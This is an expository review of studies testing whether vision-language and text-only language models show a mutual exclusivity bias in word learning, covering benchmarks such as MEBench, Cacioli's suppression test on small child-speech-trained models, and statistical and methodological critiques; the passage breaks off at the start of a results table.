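The new objects in MEBench were 64 abstract shapes, made in 3D software with random colours and materials so that no model could have learned names for them. The known objects came from a collection of 105 everyday categories, such as cars and dogs. A program scattered known and new objects around computer-generated living rooms and bedrooms. Each condition had 100 scenes seen from 25 viewpoints, and the researchers used only views in which every object was visible. They ran each model three times,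 with different views and different pairings of words and shapes, and the results barely changed.

The words are less novel to the models than the shapes, since they include "dax" and "toma", which were used in studies of people. If this familiarity helped the models exclude known objects, the effect was small.

The task has two parts. The model must first locate the known objects ("Where is the cat?") and then the new one ("Where is the dax?"). It answers by marking a region of the picture, which counts as correct if the overlap with the true region is at least half of the area that the two regions cover together. The main score uses only trials on which the model found all the known objects, because a model that does not recognise the cat has no basis for ruling it out:

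ME score = (N − K) / (N + K)

N is the probability that the model gives the new label to the new object, and K is the probability that it gives that label to a known object. The score runs from −1 to 1. Trials on which the model marks the background or gives no answer count towards neither N nor K.

The table gives the 2025 scores for six models. The last two columns show the share of object choices that went to the new object, calculated as (1 + ME score) / 2.

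| Model | ME score, one known object | ME score, two known objects | New object chosen, one known | New object chosen, two known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.472 | 0.050 | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 0.263 | −0.286 | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 0.025 | −0.421 | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | −0.035 | −0.477 | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.063 | −0.419 | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.112 | −0.682 | 44% | 16% |
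| Guessing among the objects | 0 | −0.333 | 50% | 33% |

Thai and colleagues call the bias weak because most scores are near zero or negative, and because a second known object lowers them by 0.46 on average. Even "weak" overstates the bias in some of these results. OMG-LLaVA's score with two known objects, for example, reflects a clear preference for known objects.

The drop is smaller than it looks, because a model that guessed among the objects would also fall from 0 to −0.33 when a second known object was added. With two known objects, CogVLM still picks the new one more often than chance, F-LMM is near chance, and the other four pick it less often than chance. None of them matches the children in Lewis and colleagues' museum study, who chose the new object on 84 percent of familiar-novel trials, equivalent to an ME score of 0.68.

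Gemini's score is based on few answers because it marked no region for the new object nearly 90 percent of the time. Thai and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from describing things that aren't there. CogVLM, which was trained on data in which every phrase has a matching region, always marked one. When Gemini marked no region, it neither excluded the known object nor called it a dax, so its low score is weak evidence about how it treats names.

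All the models also did better when the prompt listed the objects as "a dog, a cat, and a dax" before asking where the dax was. This list implies that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which a child has to infer. The improvement may therefore come from the wording of the prompt rather than from a mutual exclusivity bias.

In another condition, each picture held one known object and two new ones, so ruling out the known object was not enough to identify the dax. When the prompt described where the objects were, Gemini's rate of correct answers rose by 27 percentage points, about eleven times its starting rate, which implies a rise from roughly 2 percent to 29 percent. With these descriptions, Gemini could evidently find some of the abstract shapes.

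These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and most specialise in locating objects, so their scores are a poor guide to how the general-purpose models of late 2026 would perform. The researchers tested each model with the prompt its developers recommended and note that other prompts could give different results.

### Calling a chair a "blomwich"

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a model will use an invented name it has just learned for something. They generated pictures of 30 known things (such as a chair or a golden retriever), 30 combinations of known things (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 objects unlike anything that exists. They gave each one an invented three-token name, such as "blomwich" for the chair, and then altered every picture in up to 11 ways and up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts or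 changing the colour. This produced 19,176 images.

In the naming task, each model received the original picture with its invented name, four other captioned pictures, and then an altered version of the original with a blank for the name. The five models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo 2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them used the invented name least for known things, more for the combinations, and most for the fully novel objects. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use ordinary names, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented names most.

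Tür and colleagues say this pattern echoes mutual exclusivity, but it may only reflect how familiar the ordinary names are. A model has encountered "chair" with pictures of chairs many times and "blomwich" once. If it produced the most familiar name for each pictured object, it would write "chair" for the chair and use the invented name only for an object that had no other. It could do this even if it had learned "blomwich" as a valid second name for the chair, just as people who know the word "canine" still say "dog".

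The prompt may have given the ordinary names an extra advantage. Its four extra pictures, each with a one-word caption, were the most similar to the original in a pool of 20,000. For a chair, some of these were probably other chairs, captioned "chair". When the researchers chose the extra pictures at random or by colour, Qwen2-VL used the invented names 6 to 10 percent more. That figure is an average over all kinds of object, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap between chairs and novel objects came from the captions.

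For the three open models, the researchers also compared the log-probabilities of the invented and ordinary names. They argue that a model merely repeating recent words would give both about the same probability. This is doubtful, because the invented name always occurs in the prompt and the ordinary name may not. A better argument against mere repetition is that the models used the invented name much less for known objects, even though it occurs in the prompt for every kind of object. But they could have done so because the known objects' ordinary names were well practised.

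A second task is more relevant to mutual exclusivity. The model saw the original picture with the sentence "Let's call the object in this image" followed by an invented name such as "blomwich". It then saw an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both objects could have that name. A learner that allows each object only one name should be reluctant to accept "blomwich" for a chair. The models' ratings hardly differed between known and novel objects. This is only weak evidence against mutual exclusivity, because the prompt included an instruction to accept the name and some models agree too readily. When the researchers showed Qwen2-VL two entirely different objects, it gave a 6, meaning "agree", in 30 percent of cases.

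Thirty English speakers also did the rating task, giving 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs of pictures. They did not do the naming task, so it is unknown whether people would also keep calling the chair a chair. People and models largely agreed on which alterations mattered, with rank correlations from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini (1 means identical order). But the models applied the names more broadly. Halfway through the sequence of alterations, people's average ratings for missing parts and distorted shapes had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated novel objects two points lower than known ones. These results concern how much an object can change and still keep its name, which has little to do with whether it can have two names.

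According to the competition account of children's behaviour, a strong existing name for an object stops them from accepting a new one, so familiarity and exclusion are hard to separate even in principle. One useful check would be whether "chair" becomes less probable once a model has accepted "blomwich" for the same object, a version of what Merriman and Bowman called correction. Another would be to show the chair and a novel object in one picture and introduce a new word, as MEBench does.

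### Models that only read

A text-only model can take part in such experiments if someone describes the pictures. *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested large language models this way, using puzzles about simple coloured solids. Each puzzle has six pictures captioned in invented words, and the solver must choose which of five captions fits a seventh picture. In the hardest naming task, every picture shows three objects with three words, and the solver has to compare pictures to work out which word belongs to which object. The models did well at naming objects and their attributes but far worse on everything else, including words for numbers and spatial relations.

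The tasks used by Jiang and colleagues involve choosing referents for invented words, but they don't test exclusion. The puzzles follow mutual exclusivity, since no two words in a puzzle have the same meaning. A solver could use this to eliminate candidates, or could instead track which words and descriptions occur together. In the naming tasks, no familiar name competes with a new one.

Exclusion in text would also require a model to keep two objects apart when they are described only in sentences. *LIEDER* (2024) tested how language models track the things a text introduces. The models could detect whether a thing existed and whether there was one or several, but they had trouble detecting that a later phrase introduced something new. Their accuracy improved when the text explicitly described the two things as different.

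There still seems to be no direct equivalent of the ball-and-whisk test for large text-only models. Such a test would be awkward to write, because the writer has to mention the whisk without naming it, and calling it "a thing with no name" reveals the answer. Cacioli ran the closest existing test on much smaller models.

### When a known form blocks a new one

Children who say "goed" eventually stop, and one explanation is that they keep hearing "went" where "goed" would have fitted. Linguists call this statistical preemption. It resembles mutual exclusivity in that an established expression blocks an alternative. But preemption concerns two ways of saying the same thing rather than a choice between objects, and it builds up over many encounters, whereas a child can rule out a ball as the meaning of "dax" on first hearing the word.

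In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), Bonial, Post and colleagues tested preemption with adjectives such as "asleep". English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found in a 2011 study that people extended this restriction to invented adjectives that resembled "asleep". Bonial and colleagues gave models 40 pairs of sentences with familiar adjectives and 40 with invented ones, such as "asneld" for "asleep" and "blelming" for "sleeping". The table shows how often people and models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

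| | Like "asleep", familiar | Like "sleeping", familiar | Like "asleep", invented | Like "sleeping", invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

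Every model showed the restriction with familiar words. With invented words, people showed a gap of 26 percentage points, while the gap was 7.5 points or less in three models and reversed in the other two. The reversals are small; GPT-5.4's amounts to four sentences out of 40. The exact percentages aren't comparable, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two, but no model in the table comes close to the human gap.

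The models could group "asneld" with "asleep". When Bonial and colleagues had them sort the invented adjectives into the two classes, they were right nearly every time, but they did not apply the restriction when choosing a sentence. The models extended restrictions connected with meaning to invented words somewhat better. People say "pulled a trailer to me" rather than "pulled me a trailer", and GPT-4o mini mostly kept this distinction for invented verbs when earlier sentences had made their meaning clear.

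Bonial and colleagues conclude that models learn from what occurs in text but make little use of what is missing from it. They cite a later experiment, *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026), which used speech from CHILDES and removed sentences like "she made the baby cry" from the training text. If such sentences block the mistake "she cried the baby", removing them should make the mistake more probable. Removing the pattern for all verbs at once had a weak effect of this kind, but removing it for individual verbs made the mistake less probable, so the correct sentences had apparently raised its probability.

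## The suppression test in text-only models

In March 2026 Cacioli tested suppression in much smaller models, which had learned only from transcripts of speech to children.

### A scene in two sentences

The baseline text is "there is a ball and a cup. this is a", and the model computes the probability that each word comes next. The test text adds one sentence in the middle: "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a". Because this is the only difference, any change in the probabilities comes from the added sentence.

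Most adult readers would probably continue the test text with "cup", because one of the two objects is the ball and so the other must be the cup. If a model does something equivalent, the inserted sentence should make "ball" less probable and "cup" more probable, which is called suppression. If the model instead tends to reuse words it has just processed, the sentence should make "ball" more probable, which is called repetition priming.

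The score is the change in the log-probability of the named noun:

change = log P("ball" | test text) − log P("ball" | baseline text)

A positive number means priming and a negative number means suppression. Cacioli uses the opposite sign. Comparing the same noun across the two texts removes the effect of how common it is. If "ball" occurs far more often than "cup" in speech to children, it has the same advantage in both texts.

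Here is an example with invented probabilities, with their natural logarithms in brackets.

| Next word | Baseline | Test, if the model primes | Test, if the model suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 0.10 (−2.30) | 0.20 (−1.61) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| "cup" | 0.08 (−2.53) | 0.06 (−2.81) | 0.12 (−2.12) |
| Change for "ball" | | +0.69 nats | −0.69 nats |

The probability of "ball" doubles in the priming column and halves in the suppression column, so the two changes are the same size in nats.

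The score can mislead because it follows only the named noun. Suppose the probability of "ball" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while that of "cup" rises from 0.08 to 0.24. The score is still +0.69 nats, yet the model now gives "cup" the higher probability, as a reader would. This could happen if a sentence like "that is a ball" makes the name of *any* toy more likely in the next sentence. A rise in "ball" shows that the model did not suppress the name, but we also need the probability of "cup" to tell whether the model chose the wrong object.

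### Forty-five models

Cacioli trained 45 models with the architecture of GPT-2. The models came in three sizes, with 2.9, 8.9 and 33.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and models of each size trained for 5, 10 or 20 epochs (complete passes through the training text). Each of the nine combinations of size and training length, or cells, has five models that differ only in their random seed, which determines such things as the starting values of the parameters.

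All the models were trained on AO-CHILDES, the collection of about four million words of speech to children. Their perplexity ranged from 15.2 for the best model to 57.8 for the weakest, so they differ considerably in how well they predict this kind of speech.

The test used ten pairs of familiar nouns, such as "ball" and "cup". Each cell produced 100 cases, 20 from each of its five models.

In Cacioli's pilot tests, autoregressive models primed instead of suppressing, while earlier sentences had no effect on the masked model BabyBERTa. Cacioli then preregistered the main experiment, which tested whether the priming would hold across model sizes and training lengths. One registered hypothesis was that priming would grow each time the text repeated the name. Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing the most favourable sizes, nouns or analyses after seeing the results, which matters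 here because 45 models and several conditions offer many opportunities to do so.

### Naming the ball makes "ball" more likely

Cacioli found priming in all nine cells. In each, the named noun became more likely in 85 to 100 percent of cases. The average rise ranged from 0.58 to 1.49 nats across the cells, so the inserted sentence multiplied the noun's probability by about 1.8 to 4.4. None of the 45 models showed suppression on average.

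More training reduced priming in the two larger model sizes but increased it in the smallest. This may be because a model has to learn to reuse a recent word before it can learn when not to, and the smallest models were still learning to reuse words after 20 epochs, but Cacioli's data don't test this explanation.

Cacioli tested the effect of repetition by varying how often the text named the object, from zero to three times. On average, priming rose with repetition in every cell. The registered hypothesis was stricter and required priming to rise at every step. In eight of the nine cells, most cases met this requirement. In the ninth, which held the largest models after 20 epochs, only 48 percent did. This is still far above the roughly 4 percent expected by chance, since four numbers in random order rise at every step one time in 24.

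Most of the exceptions came at the second and third naming. Each of these steps raised the probability in 96 to 100 percent of cases in models trained for 5 epochs, compared with 60 to 80 percent in models trained for 20. Cacioli suggests that the better models had learned that parents in conversation eventually stop repeating a noun, so each further repetition raises its probability less. This seems plausible, but the pattern could also arise because a word's probability has less room to rise once it is high.

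The first naming matters more for the question of suppression. In the largest models after 20 epochs, going from no naming to one naming raised the probability of the noun in only 60 percent of cases, compared with at least 85 percent in the main test. Priming was more common than suppression in both parts of the experiment, but it was less consistent than the main test alone suggests.

Repetition had the opposite effect on children in the nearest comparable experiment. The more often children in the study by Lewis and colleagues heard one object named, the more likely they were to choose the other object for a new word. The two results do not directly contradict each other, however, because Lewis and colleagues measured which object children chose for an unfamiliar word, whereas Cacioli measured the probability of a familiar word.

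### What a hundred cases are worth

Cacioli reports that priming was significant in every cell, with *p* below 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. That number is the probability of getting at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The 100 cases are not independent, so this calculation does not give the correct *p*-value.

The ten pairs contain only nine different nouns, so nouns repeat across pairs. The five models in a cell have the same architecture, training text and number of epochs, and their results were nearly identical. If "ball" primes strongly in one of them, it will almost certainly do so in the other four, so running those four adds little information.

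*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for test results that come in related groups, or clusters:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error of the average, n is the number of cases, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two cases, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different cases in the same cluster and counts each pair in both orders. If the cases in a cluster are unrelated, these products cancel out and the standard error does not change. If the cases in a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

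In Cacioli's experiment, the 100 cases could form 20 clusters of five, each containing one test item's scores from the five seeds. If the five scores in each cluster were identical, the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the ordinary one. Grouping the cases by their nine nouns instead gives clusters of about 11, and the factor could be as high as 3.3. Errors this large are apparently not unusual. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that uncorrected standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

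After the correction, the results would still favour priming over chance, but the evidence would be many orders of magnitude weaker than published. If each cell has 20 independent cases and 17 of them show priming, the probability of getting at least that many by coin toss is about 0.001. If there are only nine independent cases, one for each noun, the probability is about 0.002 if all nine show priming and 0.02 if eight do.

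Adding seeds shows whether another model trained in the same way would treat these nouns similarly, but more nouns are needed to test whether the result holds for words like "spoon", "truck" or "blanket". The psychology workflow recommends a statistical model with crossed random effects, which gives every test item and every independently started session its own offset from the average. Applied here, with the trained models in place of sessions, this analysis would separate the variation between nouns from the variation between seeds. With so few nouns, its estimates for the rest of a child's vocabulary would probably be very uncertain.

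### Whether better models would stop priming

Cacioli compared each model's perplexity with its priming to check whether the lack of suppression could be explained by the models being poor at language modelling. Models with lower perplexity generally primed less, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The largest models after 20 epochs showed roughly half as much priming as the smallest after 5. All 45 models were still on the priming side of zero, and Cacioli concludes that priming weakens towards a stable level without turning into suppression.

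That is what happened within the range of models tested. Outside that range, the conclusion depends on which curve is fitted to the results. A straight line predicts priming of 0.50 nats even at a perplexity of 1, where prediction is perfect. A curve based on the logarithm of perplexity fits the models better, and it predicts that priming falls to zero at a perplexity of about 5.7 and gives way to suppression below that.

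The better-fitting curve also does not level off. It predicts a steeper decline in priming as the models improve, with each one-point drop in perplexity reducing priming by more at low perplexities than at high ones. Priming could still depart from this curve and level off at perplexities below 15.2, but there are no models in that range to test this.

Cacioli answers that a perplexity of 5.7 is well below what a model can reach without merely memorising its training text. This is probably right for a model that learns from four million words, because people are not that predictable even when they talk to toddlers. But a limit on how well models can predict speech gives no reason to think that a model which did reach 5.7 would still prime. The extrapolation is also long, since going from 15.2 to 5.7 means improving by about 1 nat per token, and the whole range from the weakest model to the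 best spans only 1.3 nats.

The correlation is less certain than its *p*-value of 0.0002 implies, because that calculation treats the 45 models as independent. If there are only nine independent observations, one for each cell, a correlation of the same strength would have a *p*-value of about 0.14. The smallest models also primed more after further training, even though that training should have lowered their perplexity. Perplexity therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much a model primes, and a single curve through all three sizes hides this.

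### "This" and "that"

The main test contains no new words, and the correct continuation follows from the scene without any assumption about how names work. There is one ball and one cup, so if "that" is the ball and "this" is the other object, "this" must be the cup. A reader who accepts that objects can have several names would reach the same answer.

The reasoning requires "this" and "that" to refer to different objects. If they refer to the same object, as when a parent says "That's a ball. This is a ball you can throw", a learner who believed that every object has exactly one name should be *more* confident of hearing "ball" again. Mutual exclusivity therefore predicts suppression when there are two objects and priming when there is only one.

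Suppose a reader considers only "ball" and "cup" as continuations and gives each a probability of 0.5 in the baseline text. For the test text, the reader assigns probability s to "this" and "that" being the same object. The probability of "ball" is then also s, so the score is log(s / 0.5), which depends only on s.

| Reader's probability that "this" and "that" are the same object | Change for "ball" |
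|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.61 nats |
| 0.3 | −0.51 nats |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.34 nats |
| 0.9 | +0.59 nats |

The score alone does not show whether a model ignores reference or takes "this" and "that" to be the same object. A perfectly logical reader who was 90 percent sure that the speaker was still talking about the same thing would show priming of 0.59 nats, about as much as the models in Cacioli's lowest cell. The models probably do not reason this way, and copying recent words is a simpler explanation. The largest cell average, 1.49 nats, is also well above the 0.69 nats that such a reader could show even when certain.

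English speakers often use both "this" and "that" for the same object. In *Children's understanding of demonstratives*, Glauer, Sixtus and colleagues (2024) describe someone who asks for "that apple". The listener picks one up and asks "This one?", and the first person answers "Yes, that one." The word changes because the two people are in different places. A single speaker who walks across the room also has to switch words.

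Listeners usually have more than the words to go on. Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, review evidence that speakers often point or glance when they say "this" or "that". In one experiment they describe, participants had to tell a partner which object to move on a tablet. Participants used these words freely when the two could see each other's eyes, but switched to other descriptions when goggles hid their eyes, apparently because they knew that "this" alone would not help their partner much.

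Cacioli's models were trained and tested on text alone. Diessel and Coventry examined recordings of ten English-learning children under 25 months and found that "this", "that", "here" and "there" made up about 8 percent of everything the children said. Such words are probably very common in speech to children too, but a model trained on the text of that speech has little evidence about when a switch from "that" to "this" marks a switch to another object.

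Speech can also signal a contrast through stress. Someone who says "*That* is a ball. *This* is a…" and stresses the first word of each sentence is clearly referring to two different things. The written test lacks stress, which decided the choices of the two-year-olds in *Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?*. Those children heard stress on a noun rather than on "this", but their behaviour makes it risky to assume that a plain printed sentence signals a contrast.

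### How models handle two objects in a text

Much larger models have had trouble with a similar step. In Zhu and Frank's *LIEDER* test, most models did not reliably treat "The dog is very cute" as odd after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too." They did better when Mark owned "a *different* dog".

The same change would improve the suppression test. If the text ended with "the other one is a" instead of "this is a", the reader would no longer have to guess whether the speaker had moved on to another object. If priming still occurred, it would be much stronger evidence that the model fails to use the contrast. If priming disappeared, the original result would have been mainly due to the words "this" and "that".

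Size may be another obstacle. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether models can track objects in short stories. Characters carry objects from place to place, and the model has to give a higher probability to the sentence that gives an object's correct final location. The stories range from one object in one place to four objects moving among four places.

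The smallest model in that study, with 70 million parameters, chose the right one of two answers 53.5 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Within the same family of models, accuracy rose steadily with size, matching the human participants at 410 million parameters and reaching 89.6 percent at 12 billion. Cacioli's largest model has less than half as many parameters as that 70-million-parameter model, so it might fail at any task that involves keeping two objects distinct, whether or not names matter.

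The comparison is limited because a stationary ball and cup make an easier scene than four moving objects, and because Drożdż and Heilbron's models had learned from general text rather than speech to children. Still, a test of whether a model excludes names should also check that the model can follow the scene. Experimenters check this in children when they mix in requests for the familiar object.

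### A text-only model that passes over a repeated name

A network trained only on text does not always repeat, and the original GPT-2 is the best-studied exception. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how its smallest version completes a sentence that starts with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model tends to answer "Mary", although "John" appears more often and more recently.

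The word pattern is almost the same as in Cacioli's test. Two names appear, one of them appears again, and the model has to predict the next name. A model that simply favoured repeated words would output "John" here, just as it would output "ball" in that test.

The researchers traced the behaviour to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In their account, the network first detects that "John" has occurred twice. One group of heads then stops later heads from attending to either occurrence of "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". Another group works against this answer, making the model less confident in it. The researchers speculate that this limits the penalty when the answer is wrong.

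*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 gave the expected name 79.7 percent of the time on the same kind of sentence.

This shows that the architecture Cacioli used can learn to pass over a repeated name from text alone. But even the smallest GPT-2 is more than three times as large as Cacioli's largest model and learned from far more text, most of it written for adults.

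The sentences also differ in ways that make the task with John and Mary easier. People rarely give drinks to themselves, and a sentence about John doing so would normally use "himself". "John" also refers to one particular person, whereas "ball" can refer to many things, so it is normal to say "this is a ball too" after "that is a ball". In Cacioli's text, the repetition is odd only because the opening sentence mentions one ball and one cup. GPT-2's success shows that a repeated word does not always prime an autoregressive model to produce it again, but because of these differences, it does not predict that GPT-2 would suppress "ball".

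### The scope of the claim

Much of this is compatible with Cacioli's claims, which are limited in scope. Cacioli argues that the kind of input a learner gets limits which ways of handling reference it can acquire, and that speech to children, in text form and in amounts a child might hear, favours repetition. Cacioli does not claim that learning from the distribution of words is inadequate for working out reference in general, or that exclusion requires anything inborn, and leaves open whether other architectures, other training objectives or much larger models would behave differently. GPT-2's treatment of John and Mary is consistent with this position.

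The statement is a good reply to anyone who reads the experiment as proof that text can never teach exclusion, but a weaker reply to doubts about what the score measures. Cacioli defines mutual exclusivity as a bias towards matching *new* words with *new* referents. Some of Cacioli's conditions used invented words, but the headline result comes from a test with ten pairs of familiar nouns for familiar objects. That test measures whether a model uses the contrast between two objects in a text to predict which noun comes next. A learner could do this perfectly without any bias about new words, or could have the bias and still fail because it had lost track of what "this" meant.

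### What people would do with the same sentences

Cacioli's prediction that "ball" should fall assumes that people would expect "cup". Adults probably would, but a human baseline on the same sentences would test this.

The simplest version would ask one group of adults to complete the baseline text and another to complete the test text. Suppose that 50 of 100 people wrote "ball" after the baseline text and 5 of 100 did after the test text. The natural log of 5/50 is −2.3, so people would show suppression of 2.3 nats, on the same scale as the models. If 40 of 100 wrote "ball" after the test text instead, suppression would be only 0.2 nats. The models would still differ from people in direction, but their failure to suppress would look like a much smaller fault.

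Human results can also change how we interpret a model's errors. Zhu and Frank recruited 80 English speakers to rate the sentences about dogs from 1 to 7. The models preferred "The dog is very cute" when the clause that introduced the dog came immediately before it, and did worse when another clause came in between. People's ratings showed a similar preference, so this no longer looked like a defect in the models. But there was a real gap between the models and people on one of the comparisons that involved two dogs, where people were right 75 percent of the time and all but one of the models did no better than chance.

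Drożdż and Heilbron likewise found that people often made mistakes. Their 48 participants read each story once under a time limit. When they chose between answers, their accuracy averaged 79.3 percent, ranging from 89 percent for the simplest stories to 76 percent for the hardest ones they read. The average is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 percent on the task. These results suggest that a competent model need not score 100 percent.

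Testing adults is only a first step toward a claim about how children learn words, and testing children would be difficult because many of them have not mastered "this" and "that". Glauer and colleagues review English studies in which the estimated age of understanding ranges from three to seven. In one study, only 5 of 36 children between two and four seemed to understand the two words completely.

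In an online study, Glauer and colleagues tested 73 German-speaking children aged five to seven and 74 adults. A speaker referred to one of two identical balls from different positions, using either the German words "dies" and "das" or the invented pair "schmi" and "schmu". The adults did well, but the children scored below chance with both pairs. Their answers suggested that they treated the words as labels and expected a ball called "dies" to keep that name after the speaker moved. German may have made the task harder, because "dies" and "das" mark near and far less clearly than "this" and "that". But the children also scored below chance with the invented pair, so the weak contrast in German cannot be the whole explanation.

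A child who treats "this" and "that" as labels would probably take them to name two different objects in Cacioli's sentences, and would then answer "cup". That answer would count as suppression. Mutual exclusivity might well be the cause, but the child would be applying it to "this" and "that" rather than to "ball".

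## Invented words and control conditions in text-only models

Cacioli tested familiar nouns and also invented words, which come closer to what a child faces on hearing "dax". Such a test needs an invented word and an object without a name. Both are hard to supply in text, because a word that never occurred in training has no learned embedding, and a text can introduce an object only by using words for it.

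### A word with no learned embedding

A child who hears "dax" for the first time can notice that the word is new, but a language model receives only the word's embedding. If training never adjusted the numbers in that embedding, they are still the values that the experimenter or the software assigned. Nortje and colleagues point out that a test with such a word compares learned numbers with random ones, rather than something familiar with something new.

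Giving new words random embeddings can severely disrupt a model's output. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of the smallest GPT-2 and gave them small random embeddings. When the model then continued the sentence "Dogs are great because they are", it produced only "Aragorn" and "Frodo".

This happens because of how the model turns embeddings into probabilities. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies h with each word's embedding, e, to get a score for that word:

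P(word) = exp(h · e) / sum of exp(h · e) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training determines only the differences between scores, not their general level. A new embedding close to zero gives a score of about 0 in every context. Suppose the 50,000 trained words all have scores around −20. Their exponentials add up to only 0.0001, so the new word, with exp(0) = 1, gets more than 99.9 percent of the probability. If the trained scores are around +5 instead, the exponentials add up to about 7.4 million and the new word gets almost nothing.

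Hewitt found the problem in the smallest GPT-2 but not in a larger version. The same test could therefore give opposite results on these two models for a reason unrelated to word learning.

Hewitt recommends setting a new word's embedding to the average of all existing embeddings. The new word's probability can then never exceed 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of words already in the vocabulary, because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. This suits Hewitt's purpose of preparing a model for further training, but it would largely predetermine the result of a test of exclusion. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0125 percent, and almost any familiar noun that fits the sentence would be more probable than the invented word in every context.

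### Ways of supplying the missing numbers

Researchers who train their own networks can include the new word in training, as Gulordava and colleagues did by using new items as wrong answers. With photographs, however, when the loss made only objects compete, the new words' embeddings stayed random and the results varied widely from run to run.

An earlier experiment suggests how much such wrong answers can contribute. Vong and Lake (2020), in *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs*, trained networks on scenes of two handwritten digits with two words, leaving out one digit and its word. They then added one scene with the new digit, a familiar digit and the new word. The networks matched the new word to the new digit in 51 percent of runs, no better than guessing. When Vong and Lake also paired the new word with five old scenes, labelled as mismatches, the figure rose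 to 73 percent.

If they drew those five scenes at random, at least one would have contained the same familiar digit about 70 percent of the time. In many runs, then, the network may have learned directly from the training data that this digit was not a dax, and it would not have needed mutual exclusivity to avoid the wrong answer.

In their later experiments, Vong and Lake (2022) allowed the network a single learning step before the test, because a request such as "Show me the Toma" is itself information about the word. This keeps the word new for longer, but the test no longer measures how the network responds to a word it has never processed. The step also starts from random numbers, and its size depends on the learning rate, which may be why the networks' preference for the new object depended so much on the training settings.

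Spoken input needs no such step, because the network that Nortje and colleagues trained computes an embedding from a word's sound. This also leads it to confuse words that sound alike. It mistook "bus" for "boat", and tended to choose the cat for "cake" and the boat for "bench". The test words were also real English words, so the versions first trained on unlabelled speech may already have processed some of them.

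Similarly, a text model can read an invented word as a series of familiar fragments, which have trained embeddings but also bring their own associations. *Token Distillation* (2025) describes turning such a series into one token by training the token's embedding to reproduce what the model computed from the fragments. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes training the embedding on sentences that use the new word while the rest of the model stays frozen. Both methods aim to give the new token a useful meaning, which is a drawback for a test of exclusion because the word is supposed to have no meaning yet.

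Cacioli instead gave each invented word the embedding of a randomly chosen rare noun, plus 10 percent random noise, which makes the word behave like a noun. A purely random embedding would have been far from those of all the nouns, and embeddings based on an average would have made the invented words too similar to one another.

An invented word with a copied embedding also behaves like the particular noun it was copied from. If the copied word is "sundial", the model processes "there is a ball and a wug" much as it would process "there is a ball and a sundial", so the test uses a word the model has had little practice with rather than an unknown one. Cacioli repeated the procedure with ten sets of embeddings per model, which limits the influence of any one copy, but every copy has this problem. Cacioli acknowledges that the method affects the size of the results with invented words, though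 not their direction.

### The unnamed object already has a name

In Cacioli's closest equivalent to the ball-and-whisk task, the model predicts the next word after "there is a ball and a wug. the dax is the", where "wug" and "dax" stand for any two of Cacioli's invented words. The wug takes the place of the whisk, but the child has no name for the whisk, while the text has already named the wug. A reader who strictly believed that each object has one name would therefore conclude that the dax is neither the ball nor the wug.

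The competition account still predicts that "dax" will go with the wug, because "ball" is a well-practised name and should block a new name more strongly than "wug", which has occurred once. This therefore tests how strongly each name is established, and a model that failed it could still follow Markman's rule perfectly.

The text could describe the second object without naming it, as in "there is a red ball and a blue thing. the dax is". The experimenter could then compare the probabilities of "blue" and "red" as the next word. "Thing" doesn't count as a name here, because it also applies to balls. A learner that excludes named objects should favour "blue".

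Descriptions also cause problems. A detailed one, such as "a thing with wires for beating eggs", makes the word "whisk" more probable, so the object again has a name in effect, even though the text never states it. A vague one may suggest that the speaker doesn't know what the thing is called, which is hard to reconcile with the same speaker then talking about "the dax". A small model may also fail to track which colour belongs to which object. The experimenter can test for that with the ending "the ball is", which should make "red" more probable than "blue".

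### Five contexts

Cacioli tested the invented words in five contexts and counted a prediction as consistent with mutual exclusivity if the model gave "dax" a higher probability than "ball". There were eight items, so scores run from 0 to 8. The table gives the averages across all 45 models.

| Context | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
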